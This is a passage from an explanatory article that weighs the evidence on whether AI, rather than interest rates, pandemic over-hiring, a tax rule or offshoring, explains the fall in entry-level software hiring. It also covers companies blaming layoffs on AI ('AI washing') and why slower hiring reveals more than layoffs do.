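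Brynjolfsson and his co-authors think the kind of knowledge a job needs may explain the difference. Codified knowledge, such as the syntax of a programming language or the standard way to connect a website to a database, is written down and taught. Tacit knowledge comes from practice and from working with experienced people. At the online shop, it would include knowing that the accountant closes the books on the last Friday of the month and that a release that week always causes trouble. Employment has fallen among young workers in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and risen among experienced workers in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge. This pattern would be expected if AI were the cause, because language models learn from text. But tacit knowledge may offer only limited protection, since agents that read a company's messages and records could learn some of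 what only its older staff now know.

The economists call their results descriptive, and list several reasons for doubt:

- The gap shrinks when they account for education.
- Some of the divergence began before people used generative AI widely.
- The gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.
- Estimates that also control for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how the economists set them up.

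The dashboard version also follows only firms that have used ADP for five years, so it would miss a graduate who joined a start-up founded in 2024. But the August paper reports a similar pattern when it includes firms that enter or leave the data.

### Studies of hiring, and two that disagree

Software job adverts show a similar pattern. *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) compared adverts for junior and senior developers before and after ChatGPT's release. Junior adverts fell by 14% to 15% relative to senior ones. The relative fall was smaller in related technical jobs, and there was none in mechanical engineering, so a general reluctance to hire beginners is a less likely explanation. But the fall began almost immediately after the release, and in early 2023 ChatGPT could not do a junior developer's job. The first part of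 the decline must therefore have other causes, perhaps including managers' expectations of AI.

Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) compared companies instead of occupations. Using résumés and job adverts, they identified companies that were recruiting people to build generative AI into their work. Those companies then hired fewer juniors than other companies did, while their number of senior staff kept growing. Yu and Moon cite this as evidence that AI is leaving fewer jobs at the bottom of the career ladder. But a company that recruits AI specialists may also be reorganising in other ways, and may have chosen to hire fewer juniors as part of the same plan.

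Two studies point the other way. Iscenko and Millet (2026), economists at Google, attribute the fall in entry-level hiring to broader economic forces, as Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) note in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*. Part of their case is that conditions for beginners in exposed jobs began to weaken in early 2022. In a 2025 solo study using the public household survey, Chandar found little difference in overall employment between more and less exposed occupations.

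Chandar also co-wrote the payroll study, and the two findings are compatible. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of employment in the ADP sample, so even a large fall in their employment barely changes the total. The disagreement with Iscenko and Millet is real, because both sides accept that openings for beginners fell but dispute why.

### Interest rates, over-hiring, taxes and jobs abroad

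The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022. Higher rates hurt companies that raise money now against profits they expect years later, as many software companies do. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tested interest rates as an explanation in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026). They used other economists' estimates of how strongly each occupation responds to rates, and found that the jobs most exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to rates than other jobs. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. The estimates don't separate young workers from older ones, and the two groups may respond differently.

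The same article supports part of the critics' case, because once the economists removed changes that affected a whole firm, the gap for young workers became significant only in 2024. Earlier falls therefore probably had other causes. The gap has kept widening since, well after interest rates peaked. "Whatever it is," Brynjolfsson told Fortune in June, "it's not going away." For young Americans in general, the business cycle still affects job prospects most. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* finds that demand for AI skills explains a smaller but meaningful share of their recent difficulties, because it raises the requirements for entry-level jobs.

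Over-hiring in the pandemic explains well why the technology industry stopped growing. Employment at US software publishers rose by almost 9% a year before the pandemic, by more than 10% a year during it, and hardly at all after ChatGPT appeared. Crane and Soto find that employment in the industries with the most coders is now about where its earlier trend would have put it. Over-hiring explains less well why coders' share of the jobs in those industries fell, unless companies had over-hired coders in particular, which they may well have done.

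A tax change in 2022 raised the cost of employing developers relative to other staff. Until then, an American company could deduct all its software development costs from its income in the year it paid them. A law passed in 2017 required companies to spread the deduction over several years, starting in 2022. A start-up that earned $1 million that year and spent it all on developers' salaries made no profit, but it could deduct only $100,000, so it owed 21% tax on the other $900,000, or $189,000. Crane and Soto's adjustment for industries can't remove this effect, though they take some reassurance from finding a similar slowdown in industries with few coders, where the rule mattered less. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic work in 2025, so if the tax rule had been the main cause of the slowdown, hiring should have recovered more than it has.

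Offshoring is the hardest of these causes to rule out. If a bank replaces 50 developers in Ohio with 50 in Poland, coders' share of its American workforce falls just as it would if agents had replaced them. The risk of confusing the two is considerable because 29% of US developers work in computer systems design and related services, an industry that does much of its work under contract for other companies. British technology workers told NFER's researchers that employers were moving core technical jobs abroad, but NFER found this hard to trace in the data. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors controlled for how easily people can do a job remotely, a rough guide to how easily it can move overseas, and the gap for young workers remained.

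More graduates are also competing for the jobs. Hollingsworth and Forster put unemployment among recent computing graduates at about 7.1%, and attribute part of it to the huge numbers who enrolled during the coding boom. One graduate, Jack Zemke, sent out hundreds of applications and got almost no response before a civil engineering firm hired him to promote AI.

The evidence fits a mixture of causes better than any single one. Interest rates, over-hiring and the tax rule probably explain most of the fall in 2022 and 2023, when AI could do little of an engineer's work. AI is a more plausible cause of the gap that has grown since 2024.

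### Layoffs blamed on AI

Companies have sometimes credited AI with job cuts that they made for other reasons, a practice known as "AI washing". Narayanan and Kapoor examined three cases from 2026:

| Company | Cuts | The link to AI | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block, maker of Cash App | 4,000 in February | Founder Jack Dorsey said AI allowed "smaller and flatter teams" | Staff had more than tripled in the pandemic, and the company was under financial pressure |
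| Snap, maker of Snapchat | About 1,000 in April | Chief executive Evan Spiegel mainly cited AI, which he said wrote 65% of new code | An activist investor was demanding cuts, and 150 of the jobs were in one augmented reality division |
| Intuit, maker of tax and accounting software | 3,000 in May | Journalists linked the cuts to new deals with Anthropic and OpenAI | The chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI" and that the company had too many layers of management |

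Naoko Takeda, a data scientist at Block, turned down a 75% raise and left, writing that she had seen "very limited gains in productivity" from AI. She was in a good position to judge the tools, but less so to judge what Dorsey expected of them. A company that cuts jobs to save money may choose engineers because it believes AI agents will do their work. So over-hiring can explain why Block cut jobs even if AI influenced which ones it cut.

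Surveys suggest that companies are cutting jobs more because of what they expect from AI than because of what it has done so far. In a Harvard Business Review survey of more than 1,000 executives, cited by Narayanan and Kapoor, 21% said they had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2% had done so because of AI they were already using. In another survey, 59% of US hiring managers said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it is received better than financial trouble.

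Companies rarely cite AI when they report layoffs to the authorities, whatever they tell investors. Employers in New York must notify the state of mass layoffs, and since March 2025 the form has had a box to tick if AI played a part. In the first full year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none ticked it. By late May 2026 one company had, the coffee maker Nespresso, whose 46 workers were about 0.2% of the roughly 25,000 people laid off. The true share is probably higher, since ticking the box brings a company bad publicity and no benefit. But executives who tell investors that AI is replacing workers should be able to report it to the state.

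Totals of the layoffs that companies attribute to AI can therefore be too high or too low, because they include cuts like Block's and leave out those at any company that replaced people with AI without saying so.

### Why slower hiring shows more than layoffs

A company that needs fewer engineers doesn't have to dismiss any. Suppose it has 200 and 12% of them leave each year for other jobs or retirement. If it stops hiring, it will have 136 after three years, almost a third fewer, without having to announce layoffs or file notice of them. Waiting also avoids severance pay and the damage that layoffs do to morale. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that the company also keeps the people who know its systems and can tell whether an agent's work makes sense.

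The studies that separate hiring from departures support this. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors find that the gap for young workers comes mainly from companies hiring fewer of them, not from more of them leaving. The Dallas Fed finds the same for young people in exposed jobs, using data on people's first month in the labour force. The share of young entrants who found work in the most exposed group of jobs has fallen by more than 3 percentage points since November 2023. A hiring freeze mainly hurts beginners because it affects only people who don't yet have the job.

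Slower hiring is a better sign than layoffs that companies want fewer engineers, but it can have other causes besides AI. High interest rates also make companies stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. Fortune reports that Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues that beginners' troubles are part of a "low-hire, low-fire" market. To tell the causes apart, economists have to compare more and less exposed jobs in the same companies, as the payroll study does, or compare companies that adopted AI with similar ones that didn't. Chen and Stratton compared companies and found no measurable change in employment, though their estimate for engineers was imprecise.

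### What employment can reveal about a lasting role

Counting jobs by title also misses changes in the work. Wang and colleagues analysed 9.4 million US job adverts from January 2021 to June 2025, using a language model to judge how many of the tasks in each advert AI could speed up. From late 2023, the adverts became less exposed to AI. Companies shifting their hiring towards other jobs accounted for 52% of the change, and companies rewriting the tasks within the same kinds of job accounted for 39%. For example, the online shop might still advertise for a junior developer but ask them to interview customers about returns instead of writing the returns page, a change that official statistics would not record.

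A steady number of jobs can hide a large effect from automation, as it did for bank tellers. Crane and Soto used tellers to check their method on an older technology. Cash machines took over much of what tellers did, but the number of tellers stayed roughly flat from about 1980 because banks opened more branches as branches became cheaper and regulation loosened. Tellers' share of bank jobs still fell sharply. Since about 2010 the number of tellers has fallen too, as customers have started banking on their phones.

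The slowdown in software jobs could instead make the long-term outlook seem worse than it is. Crane and Soto point out that companies need time to think of new products and build them, so extra demand from cheaper software should arrive later than the savings on staff. Growth of 1% a year may be a temporary low, and it isn't enough to determine how much demand for software rises as it gets cheaper.

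The employment totals also can't show which of the main forecasts is right, because the forecasts agree about this stage. Erdil and his co-authors expect full automation eventually and Narayanan and Kapoor don't, but both groups would have predicted that in 2026 agents would write much of the code and developer employment would still grow a little. The figures are, however, evidence against the prediction that AI-written code would cause mass unemployment among engineers by now.

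Agents can't yet do an engineer's whole job, so current employment can't show whether people would still have work if agents could. The labour data are also older than the best agents. The latest official count of developers is from May 2025, when only a minority of professionals used agents every week, and the payroll study ends in June 2026. Employment among experienced developers is the most important trend to follow, because the accounts in which engineers decide, check and answer for software all depend on experience. If it began to fall while companies shipped more software, that would be much stronger evidence against a lasting role than the current shortage of entry-level jobs.
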